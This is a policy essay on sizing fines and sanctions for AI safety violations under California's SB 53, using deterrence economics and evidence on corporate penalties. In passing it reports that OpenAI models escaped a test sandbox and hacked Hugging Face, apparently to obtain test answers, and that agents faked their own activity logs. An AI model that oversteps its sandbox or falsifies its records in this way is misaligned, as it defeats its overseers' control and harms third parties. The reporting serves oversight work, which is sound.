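# How to set penalties for AI safety violations when harms are diffuse or catastrophic

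## What is being penalised, and with what tools

Penalties for AI safety violations are the fines, damages and other sanctions that AI developers and their staff face when they break a legal duty meant to keep their systems safe. Most of these duties are new. In September 2025, California enacted the first American law on the catastrophic risks of the most capable AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that it has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The question of how large a penalty should be is much older. For pollution, fraud and industrial accidents, economists' standard answer is to charge the violator for the harm, and more where violators often escape detection.

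That answer is hard to apply to AI because the harm varies so widely. A company that skips a safety test may cause no harm. It may cause a small loss to each of several million users, none of whom would find it worth hiring a lawyer. Or it may cause a loss larger than everything the company owns. When the company decides to skip the test, nobody knows which of these will happen.

### Breach and harm

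A safety violation is a breach of a legal safety duty by an AI developer or its staff, whether or not harm follows. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains typical examples of such duties. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. The state's attorney general can seek a fine for a breach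 without showing that anyone suffered a loss.

Ziosi describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to give later policy a firmer basis. If so, the main harm from a breach is lost information, since officials and the public miss a warning they might have acted on. That harm is real but very hard to value in money.

In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a framework promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused it of releasing three models without assigning any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework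 has no category for loss of control. The accusation was about missing assessments, and the Midas Project did not have to point to any injury they had caused.

A break-in by AI models can also fall outside the law's reporting rules. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from the internet). The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer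 to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it.

Whether that exception applies is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But a state emergency official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. So a developer can break SB 53 even if nobody is hurt, and an attack by its models on another company doesn't necessarily trigger the law's main reporting duty.

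California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026, under older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. On that view, the hack was a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but came from a fault that could have caused a catastrophe. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

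### Small losses and very large ones

Diffuse harm consists of many small losses to many people, each hard to trace or not worth a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes how hackers obtained the names, email addresses and locations of thousands of users. Few of those users could show how the leak had harmed them. The chatbot lawsuits that at least eight states have brought against OpenAI involve both diffuse harm and severe harm to individuals. Boone reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves. A death is a severe loss, but bad advice spread over millions of conversations does diffuse harm, since most of those who followed it will never connect it with what happened to them afterwards.

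Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass deaths or at least a billion dollars, and each law sets its own threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.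 A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Because the legal definition of catastrophic harm requires a "single incident", it excludes diffuse harm, however large the total. Suppose a faulty model costs two million people $1,000 each in separate conversations. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single incident reaches it. This narrow definition may spread, since Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, recommended in its Advanced AI Framework that federal law follow California's wording.

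### The tools

A civil fine, called a civil penalty in American statutes, is money that a violator pays to the state without a criminal conviction. Legislators can authorise it for the breach alone, so it can apply even when nobody has been harmed.

Damages go to the people harmed. Compensatory damages are meant to put victims where they would have been without the harm, and punitive damages are added to punish or deter. In some fields, legislators instead set a fixed sum per violation so that victims don't have to prove what they lost. The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* describes a privacy suit that claims $5,000 per violation under a California statute of this kind, which could total billions of dollars across millions of users.

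Whether victims can recover compensation depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. A liability cap legally limits what a defendant must pay, whatever the harm. Compulsory insurance requires a developer to buy cover in advance, so that money is available when victims claim and an insurer has its own reasons to examine the risk. A personal sanction falls on an executive or employee rather than the company, and may be a fine, the loss of a bonus, a ban from office or a prison term.

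Authorities rarely choose just one of these. Bonta is asking for civil penalties, the profits OpenAI made from the practices in question, and a court order forcing the company to change them. A company can treat a fine as the price of continuing a practice, but a court order requires it to stop.

Anthropic's framework has a similar mixture. It proposes civil penalties for developers that fail to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and would let penalties rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. It adds possible fines for releasing models with inadequately controlled risks, and bans on releasing further models until the developer corrects its violations. Compliance would give no immunity from ordinary liability under state law. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it is an interested party, though its position on liability goes against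 its financial interest.

### What a penalty is for

Penalties serve three aims: deterrence, compensation and retribution. The right amount depends on which one a legislator has in mind. A penalty deters if the prospect of paying it changes what developers do. It compensates if the money makes up for what victims lost. It is retributive if it gives violators what they deserve, even if no one is better off.

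Suppose two developers skip the same safety test. One's model later shuts down a hospital network, while the other's never causes any harm. If the penalty is meant to compensate victims, only the first developer owes anything. If it is meant as retribution, the answer depends on whether blame attaches to the choice or to its result, which is a long-standing dispute. Deterrence depends on how much each company expected to pay when it decided to skip the test. Legislators could create that expectation by charging both companies a moderate sum, or by charging only the unlucky one an enormous sum, provided it could pay.

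What follows is mainly about deterrence. Compensation matters too, especially after a disaster, but a government can compensate victims out of taxes without changing the developer's incentives. The economic case for deterrence starts from the fact that a developer saves money by cutting back on safety, while other people carry most of the risk. Deterrence is meant to make the developer internalise the cost of that risk, which means bearing it and so taking it into account when deciding what to do. Bonta makes the same point in his complaint, arguing that businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against an AI company's unsafe experiments.

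### Expected harm and the value of a life

Before anyone can make a developer bear the cost of a risk, someone has to measure it. The usual measure is expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

A fault that is certain to cost ten million users $50 each has an expected harm of $500 million. So does a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. Judged by expected harm, both justify the same spending on prevention. But they look very different to a court, because the first produces ten million claims too small to bring and the second usually produces no claim.

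If the harm includes deaths, the sum needs a dollar figure for those too. Government economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower that risk by one in 100,000, then together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. This doesn't estimate what any particular person's life is worth. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the same $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because of changes in prices and real incomes. The department uses the value to evaluate some of its proposed regulations.

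At this figure, 50 deaths come to $710 million and it takes about 70 to reach $1 billion, so the two thresholds in California's definition are at least of the same order of magnitude. But the statute counts serious injuries equally with deaths, and 51 serious injuries would come to much less.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small changes in everyday risks, so the figure is doubtful for an event that kills a large part of a population at once. Multiplying it by everyone alive gives a sum far beyond all the wealth in the world. For the very worst outcomes, expected harm in dollars should probably be read as a lower bound on how much prevention is worth.

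### A worked example

The following case is for comparing the tools. All its numbers are invented, and chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Developer's annual revenue | $50 billion |
| The most the developer can pay | $100 billion |
| Cost of a safeguard | $200 million a year |
| Size of the possible catastrophe | $500 billion |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the safeguard | 0.2% |
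| Yearly chance of catastrophe with the safeguard | 0.1% |
| Chance that a regulator detects a missing safeguard | 25% |

The safeguard cuts expected harm from $1 billion a year (0.2% of $500 billion) to $500 million. It costs $200 million, so society's expected net gain is $300 million, and a sensible system of penalties would lead the developer to buy it. At $14.2 million a life, a $500 billion loss is equivalent to about 35,000 deaths.

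Nobody can measure a yearly risk of 0.2% with any precision, but the conclusion holds even if the assumptions are off by a fair amount. The safeguard would still break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.1, or if the catastrophe cost $200 billion instead of $500 billion.

For the developer, the $200 million is only 0.4% of revenue, but it is a certain cost, and almost all the benefit goes to other people. If the risk is constant and independent from year to year, a developer that goes without the safeguard for a decade has about a 98% chance of saving $2 billion without a catastrophe. If the law charged developers only after a catastrophe, about 49 in 50 of those that went without the safeguard would pay nothing over the decade, and the remaining one could pay at most a fifth of the loss.

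## How large a fine must be to deter

A regulator can fine a developer for leaving out a safeguard without waiting for a catastrophe. But most violators may never be caught, so a fine that matches what the developer saved by skipping the safeguard will not deter it.

### The basic rule

The modern theory of fines starts with the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. The simplest version assumes that a company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $1. Such a company complies if

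detection probability × fine > saving from the breach.

In the worked example, the safeguard costs $200 million a year and a regulator detects a missing one 25% of the time. Ignoring any liability for a catastrophe, the smallest fine that deters is $200 million / 0.25 = $800 million for each year without the safeguard. A fine of $300 million is more than the safeguard costs, but its expected cost is only $75 million a year. A developer that omitted the safeguard every year and paid the fine whenever it was caught would therefore save $125 million a year on average.

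The $800 million is a gain-based fine, set just high enough to remove the expected profit from the breach. A harm-based fine starts from what the breach costs other people. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the field, give the formula, which they trace back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789:

harm-based fine = expected harm of the violation / detection probability.

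Leaving out the safeguard adds $500 million a year to expected harm. The fine should reflect only this increase, since some risk would remain even if the developer complied. Because three in four violations escape punishment, the harm is divided by 0.25, which gives a harm-based fine of $500 million / 0.25 = $2 billion. Strictly, the violator should also pay the state's cost of imposing the fine, since the breach caused it, but a few million dollars of legal costs would hardly change the total.

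With this fine, the developer's expected payment equals the expected harm of $500 million. This is more than the $200 million the developer would save by skipping the safeguard, so it buys the safeguard.

### Harm or gain

Both fines deter the developer in the example, but they can have different effects on a company with higher safety costs. Suppose a rival with a different kind of model would have to spend $700 million a year to reduce expected harm by the same $500 million. Under a harm-based fine, the rival would leave out the safeguard and pay an expected $500 million a year. On a cost-benefit view that is the right choice, because the safeguard costs $200 million more than it is worth. A gain-based fine would be $700 million / 0.25 = $2.8 billion, which would push the rival into buying the safeguard anyway. So gain-based fines suit conduct that nobody should engage in, or rules that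 already exempt companies whose precautions would cost more than they are worth.

The choice also depends on which quantity a regulator can estimate better. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argued that mistakes about gain are more dangerous than mistakes about harm. If an act earns someone $1,000 and a court fines them $950 because it underestimates the gain, they will go ahead for the $50 profit, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based penalty would still deter the act unless the court missed most of the harm.

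They illustrated this with a million imaginary people, each able to commit one harmful act, with gains and harms spread evenly between $1 and $100. Courts penalised only the acts whose harm appeared to exceed the gain. When the courts' estimates of gain and harm were each off by up to $1, social welfare fell by 32% under gain-based penalties and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. When the error in harm rose to as much as $25 and the error in gain stayed at up to $1, the losses were 35% under gain-based penalties and 4% under harm-based ones.

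This result depends on setting the gain-based penalty exactly equal to the estimated gain, so that even a slight underestimate makes the penalty too small to deter. Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest adding a safety margin. They thought gain plus a margin might even be the better basis where penalties are expensive to impose, since it would usually be less than the harm. In the worked example, a fine of $1.5 billion would deter the developer even if it saved $375 million a year instead of $200 million.

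For an AI developer the margin may have to be wide, because the price of a safeguard can be a small part of what the company gains by skipping it. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in nearly $1 billion a week. If the safeguard delayed a release and the developer lost $190 million in profits to a competitor, about a fifth of one week's revenue, the gain from skipping the safeguard would almost double, and the smallest fine that deters would rise from $800 million to about $1.6 billion. A regulator can estimate what a safety test costs, but will struggle to value a head start of a few days.

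Competition also complicates the standard theory's assumption that a violator's gain is a benefit to society. The assumption makes sense if a factory saves real resources by not transporting its waste, but profits that a developer takes from a competitor by releasing first are largely a transfer between the two companies. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted the assumption in general, asking what evidence there was that society places any positive value on an offender's gains from murder or arson. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if such gains don't count, the case for stopping the conduct completely becomes stronger. So a developer that willingly pays a harm-based fine to win a race hasn't shown that its breach was worth the risk.

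### Prices and sanctions

"Prices and Sanctions" (1984), by the law professor Robert Cooter, gives a more general account of when to charge for conduct and when to forbid it. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a review in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, summarises his argument. A price is money paid for doing something permitted, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. With a price, the cost rises gradually as someone does more, whereas a sanction makes it jump as soon as they move from permitted to forbidden conduct.

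Because of this jump, most people stay well clear of the line, and moderate changes in the size of a sanction affect them little. They respond much more if lawmakers move the line. With a price, the amount matters more, since many people are close to changing their minds. Cooter concluded that officials should use a sanction if they know what the right conduct is but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price if they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable.

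Many duties in AI safety law look like candidates for sanctions. Nobody can say what harm one late incident report causes, but California's legislators could decide that 15 days was long enough to file it. It is also hard to think of a case where the public would gain from a developer hiding an incident. Becker's model also implies that penalties should be high enough to eliminate such conduct, if every offence does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing.

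Decisions about how much testing is enough, or whether a model is safe to release, are harder to classify. More testing delays useful products, so there is a right amount, but lawmakers don't know it. That is a reason to use a price, but setting one requires an estimate of the harm, which may be just as uncertain. Lawmakers will probably have to set a standard here too, and accept that they may set it at the wrong level. If Cooter is right about how people respond, an error in the standard will affect developers' behaviour more than a moderate error in the fine.

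### Why not rare but enormous fines

A risk-neutral company considers only the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. Becker concluded from this that the state could deter violations just as well for less money by cutting detection close to zero and raising the fine to match. Inspectors and courts are expensive, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. In the worked example, an $80 billion fine with a 0.25% chance of detection has the same expected cost as an $800 million fine with a 25% chance.

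The developer in the example could pay an $80 billion fine, since its limit is $100 billion, but a smaller company could not. Once a fine exceeds what a company owns, raising it further adds no deterrence. The harm-based fine would exceed even the large developer's limit if the detection probability fell below 0.5%.

Risk aversion is a less obvious objection to enormous fines. A risk-averse person would rather lose $1,000 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell show that enormous fines are wasteful when people are risk-averse, because bearing the risk makes people worse off, and smaller fines with more inspections can deter equally well. This objection applies mainly to rules under which some people ought to go ahead with the act and pay the fine. If a rule is clear and courts never make mistakes, a company that complies bears no risk, however large the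 fine.

Risk aversion at least makes large penalties effective. But Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in his model means that offenders like risk. A tiny chance of a ruinous fine deters such offenders less than a good chance of a moderate one. The evidence he cited came from ordinary crimes such as burglary, so it may not apply to companies. Still, executives who expect to leave before the regulator catches anyone could behave similarly.

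Authorities may also be less likely to impose very large penalties. Becker raised the possibility that judges and juries would refuse to convict, and a court might well hesitate to take $80 billion from a company over a missing safeguard that had not yet hurt anyone. Fines would also be rare in an industry with few companies. If ten frontier developers all broke the rule every year, a 0.25% detection probability would produce one fine every 40 years on average. Developers who had never seen a regulator impose the penalty would have little reason to believe that it would.

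Existing fines may still be too low. Polinsky and Shavell thought that many were so small compared with violators' assets that governments could double them and spend less on enforcement without weakening deterrence.

### Worse violations must cost more

Punishing every breach with the maximum fine would also leave someone who has already decided to offend with no reason to stop at the lesser offence. As Stigler put it, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Fines that rise with the severity of the breach discourage the worse offence, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

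For an AI developer, the worse offence may be a cover-up. Suppose the law sets a $2 billion fine for leaving out the safeguard, and the same fine for leaving it out and also lying about it in a report to the regulator. If the lie reduces the probability of detection from 25% to 10%, it lowers the expected fine from $500 million to $200 million, so a developer that had already left out the safeguard would gain $300 million by lying. To remove that gain, the fine for the combined offence would have to be at least $5 billion, which would bring the expected fine back to $500 million at a 10% probability of detection.

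Lawmakers can't always make fines rise steeply enough with the severity of the violation. If the worst violation already carries the largest fine a company can pay, the only way to widen the gap is to lower the fines for lesser violations, and then more companies will commit those. Polinsky and Shavell show that it can still be worth setting the fine for a lesser violation below the level based on its harm, to deter offenders from committing the worse one.

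Another reason they give for graduated fines is that one inspection often uncovers several kinds of violation. A police officer by the roadside can catch both litterers and speeders, and an inspector at an AI company might find a late report while looking for a missing safeguard. Fines for serious breaches may already be at their maximum, so the state needs frequent inspections to catch them. Those inspections will also catch minor breaches, so the fines for minor breaches can be much smaller.

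### Mistakes and over-caution

So far the detection probability has covered only the chance of catching the guilty, but regulators also fine the innocent. Suppose a regulator inspects each developer with a 25% probability, and its inspections wrongly clear 10% of violators and wrongly fine 10% of those who complied. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a developer now complies if

(1 − rate of wrongful clearances − rate of wrongful fines) × inspection probability × fine > saving from the breach.

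The first term is 0.8, so the smallest fine that deters rises from $800 million to $1 billion. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence as much as wrongful clearances do, because they make compliance less rewarding. With a $1 billion fine, a violator's expected fines are $225 million a year and a compliant developer's are $25 million, so complying saves an expected $200 million a year.

The same formula raises the harm-based fine to $2.5 billion. At that level, a compliant developer expects to lose $62.5 million a year to wrongful fines. It would rationally spend up to that amount to eliminate the risk, even on tests and paperwork that made no model safer. Richard Craswell and John Calfee described in 1986 how companies facing an uncertain legal standard often take more care than it requires, to avoid being wrongly found in violation. Some of that extra care may be useful if the standard is too low,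 but some will be wasted. A company can also protect itself by giving up a valuable product.

Mistakes are especially likely if a regulator judges an AI system by testing a sample of its outputs, since a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when such a regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without also excluding compliant ones. They proved that it can do so only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is itself non-compliant. (There is also a technical condition about borderline cases.)

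Suppose a rule requires a medical model to be at least 70% accurate for both men and women. One model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. But a company that sends each query to one of them at random gets 75% for both groups and passes, without having improved either model. In Singh and colleagues' framework, the expected penalty for a mixture is the average of the expected penalties for its parts. Any penalty large enough to keep each model off the market will therefore keep the mixture off too, even though the mixture meets the rule. Raising the fine can't solve this problem, so the regulator must either change the rule or accept that it will let in some violators or keep out some compliant companies.

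### When the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

Regulators will know much less about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the price of a safeguard, and their estimate of that chance could well be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows the two fines in the worked example for three estimates of how much the safeguard reduces that chance, with the detection probability still at 25% and no wrongful fines.

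| Estimated cut in yearly chance of catastrophe | Estimated harm of the breach per year | Harm-based fine | Gain-based fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $50 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $500 million | $2 billion | $800 million |
| 1 percentage point | $5 billion | $20 billion | $800 million |

Suppose the true figure is 0.1 percentage points. A regulator that underestimates it tenfold will set a harm-based fine of $200 million, which the developer will expect to cost it $50 million. The developer will leave out the safeguard, and society will lose a net $300 million a year. If the regulator instead overestimates the figure tenfold, it will set a fine of $20 billion. The developer will buy the safeguard, as it should, but will also have a much stronger motive to be overcautious. If 10% of inspections of compliant developers ended in a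 wrongful fine, each developer would expect to lose $500 million a year, more than twice the cost of the safeguard.

The gain-based fine stays at $800 million throughout because its formula contains only the developer's saving and the detection probability. But lawmakers still need to estimate the risk to decide whether to require the safeguard. If they believed that it prevented only $50 million of harm a year, they would have no reason to make developers spend $200 million on it. If that estimate were correct but the law required the safeguard anyway, the fine would enforce a waste of $150 million a year.

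A gain-based fine still has a considerable advantage. Lawmakers can justify the duty if they are confident that the safeguard prevents more than $200 million of expected harm a year, whereas a harm-based fine requires them to estimate the harm itself. Polinsky and Shavell preferred harm-based penalties when errors in estimating harm were modest compared with the range of possible harms, but they found that the advantage of these penalties could disappear when the errors were large. For catastrophic risks from AI, a gain-based fine with a generous margin seems better, at least where lawmakers are confident about what developers should do.

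Both fines are still sensitive to errors in the detection probability. If the true probability were 2.5% instead of 25%, the smallest fine that deters would be $8 billion and the harm-based fine would be $20 billion. If the regulator still believed it was 25% and charged $2 billion, a developer that saves $200 million would face an expected fine of only $50 million a year.

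## Detection and the record of corporate fines

If companies respond to penalties as Becker assumed, doubling the chance of detection deters them as much as doubling the fine. The best evidence on whether they do comes from industries where regulators have been fining companies for decades.

### Fines on paper mills

Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its monthly releases of two common water pollutants, so the economists could see violations even if no regulator acted on them. They counted 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

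In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, so nearly all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. By the second year the effect on neighbours had shrunk to 27%. Regulators' 44 formal orders and notices, which cost the mills no money, had no detectable effect.

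The size of the fine seemed to matter much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%.

This doesn't quite refute the basic theory, because there was only about one fine for every 18 violations, and seeing a neighbour fined could easily have doubled or tripled a mill's estimate of its own risk. Regulators also didn't choose at random when to impose fines, though Shimshack and Ward controlled for lasting differences between mills. Still, the result is encouraging for AI regulators, because frontier developers are few and watch each other closely. The first fine under a new safety law could affect all of them if it was large enough for them to notice, though $48,000 would be too small.

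### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin reviewed criminologists' research on burglary, theft and other street crime and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

Only part of this carries over to companies. Longer prison sentences deter little partly because the extra years come at the end of an already long term, and few burglars plan that far ahead. A company pays a fine much sooner and has lawyers to estimate it in advance. Many corporate fines are also so low that raising them could still deter more violations. Sarah Stafford, in a study cited by Shimshack and Ward, found that companies broke hazardous-waste rules less often after the maximum penalty rose. Like individual offenders, companies probably respond to the detection probability they perceive, which may be far from the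 true one.

Evidence on corporate crime as a whole is mixed. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined the results of 58 studies. Single measures, such as a new law or a punitive sanction, had effects ranging from none to a modest reduction in offending. The clearest reductions came from studies of several measures used together. This is a reason not to rely on fines alone, but when measures are combined, it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

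### Publicity and reputation

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about violations that led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first would get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

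Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association. Other research has found that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. A press release therefore saves a lot of work for an agency with about 1,850 inspectors for more than 130 million workers, according to figures from the advocacy group National COSH in Occupational Health & Safety's *National COSH Names Annual Dirty Dozen Employers* (2026).

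Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their own workers would react. Frontier developers may have a similar fear because they compete for a small number of researchers. But journalists write about these companies every day, so one more bad story may matter less to a frontier developer than to a factory in a small town.

Investors and customers can punish a company too. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that American regulators pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The economists measured how much market value each company lost on the news, then subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the loss that only corrected for the false accounts. They attributed the rest, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation.

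Accounting fraud hurts investors, who can refuse to trust the company again, but the victims of pollution usually don't do business with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. A developer that leaks its customers' data may well lose business. One that exposes the general public to a small risk of catastrophe is more like a polluter, so regulators shouldn't count on lost business to add much to the fine.

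### When a small fine backfires

Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see the fine as a price for extra childcare, or they may have concluded that nothing worse than the fine would happen to them.

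Parents paying $3 are in a very different position from companies paying millions, and the paper mills responded to modest fines by polluting less. But the second explanation could apply to an AI developer. A company that is unsure how a regulator will react may take more care than one that knows the worst outcome is a fine it can easily afford.

### What American agencies charge for a death

Many fines are small even when people have died. Viscusi's *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State* (2018) compared the penalties of four American agencies with the value of a statistical life, which it took to be about $10 million. In 2016 the median OSHA penalty in a case involving a worker's death was $6,500, less than a thousandth of that value. For agencies operating under state plans, the median was $2,500. The table shows some of the larger cases he examined.

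| Agency | Case | Deaths | Penalty | Penalty per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA (workplaces) | BP refinery explosion in Texas City, 2005 | 15 | $21.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Food and Drug Administration | Sara Lee's contaminated meat, 2001 | about 15 | $4.4 million | $293,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (cars) | General Motors' faulty ignition switches, 2014 | 124 | $35 million | $282,000 |
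| Environmental Protection Agency | DuPont's chemical releases, 2014 | 1 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |

The agency penalized General Motors for failing to report the defect. The penalty came to $2.7 million for each of the 13 deaths the company had documented by then, but the count later rose to 124. BP's penalty was a record at the time, and the company agreed to correct the hazards OSHA had found. Four more workers died at the site over the next three years. In 2009 OSHA found 270 failures to make the promised corrections and 439 new wilful violations.

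Statutory limits prevent most of these agencies from imposing much larger fines. The limits have risen since Viscusi wrote, but mainly with inflation. OSHA (2026) lists a maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. These maximums are unchanged from 2025 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October price index that the law requires for the annual increase.

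The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* caps car safety fines at $27,874 per violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations. The Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so the larger cap is less than the value of ten lives. *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, caps water pollution fines at $68,445 a day. At that rate, a single violation would have to last about seven months for the fine to equal the value of one statistical life.

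Viscusi's comparison leaves out some of what companies pay. Takata, which made exploding airbags linked to 11 American deaths, paid the government $25 million but had to pay another $975 million in restitution. Viscusi argues that counting such payments would usually change little. If a company paid a $10 million penalty and $1 million to the victim's family, it would pay only 10% too much, and the excess would help make up for deaths that regulators never connect to a violation. His argument is weaker where private damages reach millions of dollars per death, as they sometimes do in the United States.

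He proposes letting agencies fine companies up to $10 million per death, with no total limit when many people die. For wilful or repeated workplace violations, he would set a minimum of $10 million per death and a maximum of $100 million. The maximum is for companies that hide what they do. If regulators detect one fatal violation in ten, dividing $10 million by 0.1 gives $100 million. He notes that neither courts nor federal agencies have yet adjusted penalties for the probability of detection in this way.

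Higher limits might not be enough. The median penalty for a death was below even the old $7,000 limit for one serious violation, so agencies were not using all the power they had. Viscusi hopes that a $10 million limit would change their idea of a normal penalty. For AI, a charge per death has the further problem that a company pays nothing until someone dies. In the worked example, leaving out the safeguard adds about 35 expected deaths a year, but in nearly every year it causes none.

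### Who would notice a breach at an AI company

The probability of detecting a safety violation depends heavily on the kind of breach. A regulator can sample the river below a paper mill, but when an AI developer skips a test on a model it uses only internally, there is nothing outside the company to inspect. If a developer fails to publish a safety framework, anyone can see that it is missing. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's public documents to accuse the company of leaving out risk tiers. An incident like the Hugging Face hack has an outside victim who may notice it. But if a developer misdescribes the risks of an internal model in a confidential summary, perhaps only a few employees will know.

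Fines should reflect these differences. In the worked example, the smallest fine that deters would fall from $800 million to about $222 million at a 90% detection probability, and rise to $4 billion at 5%. A law with one maximum for every breach will tend to under-deter breaches that are hard to detect.

Governments can also try to make hidden breaches easier to find. Ziosi and her co-authors describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence and giving public bodies the power to check it. They recommend strengthening the organisations that evaluate AI systems and making sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

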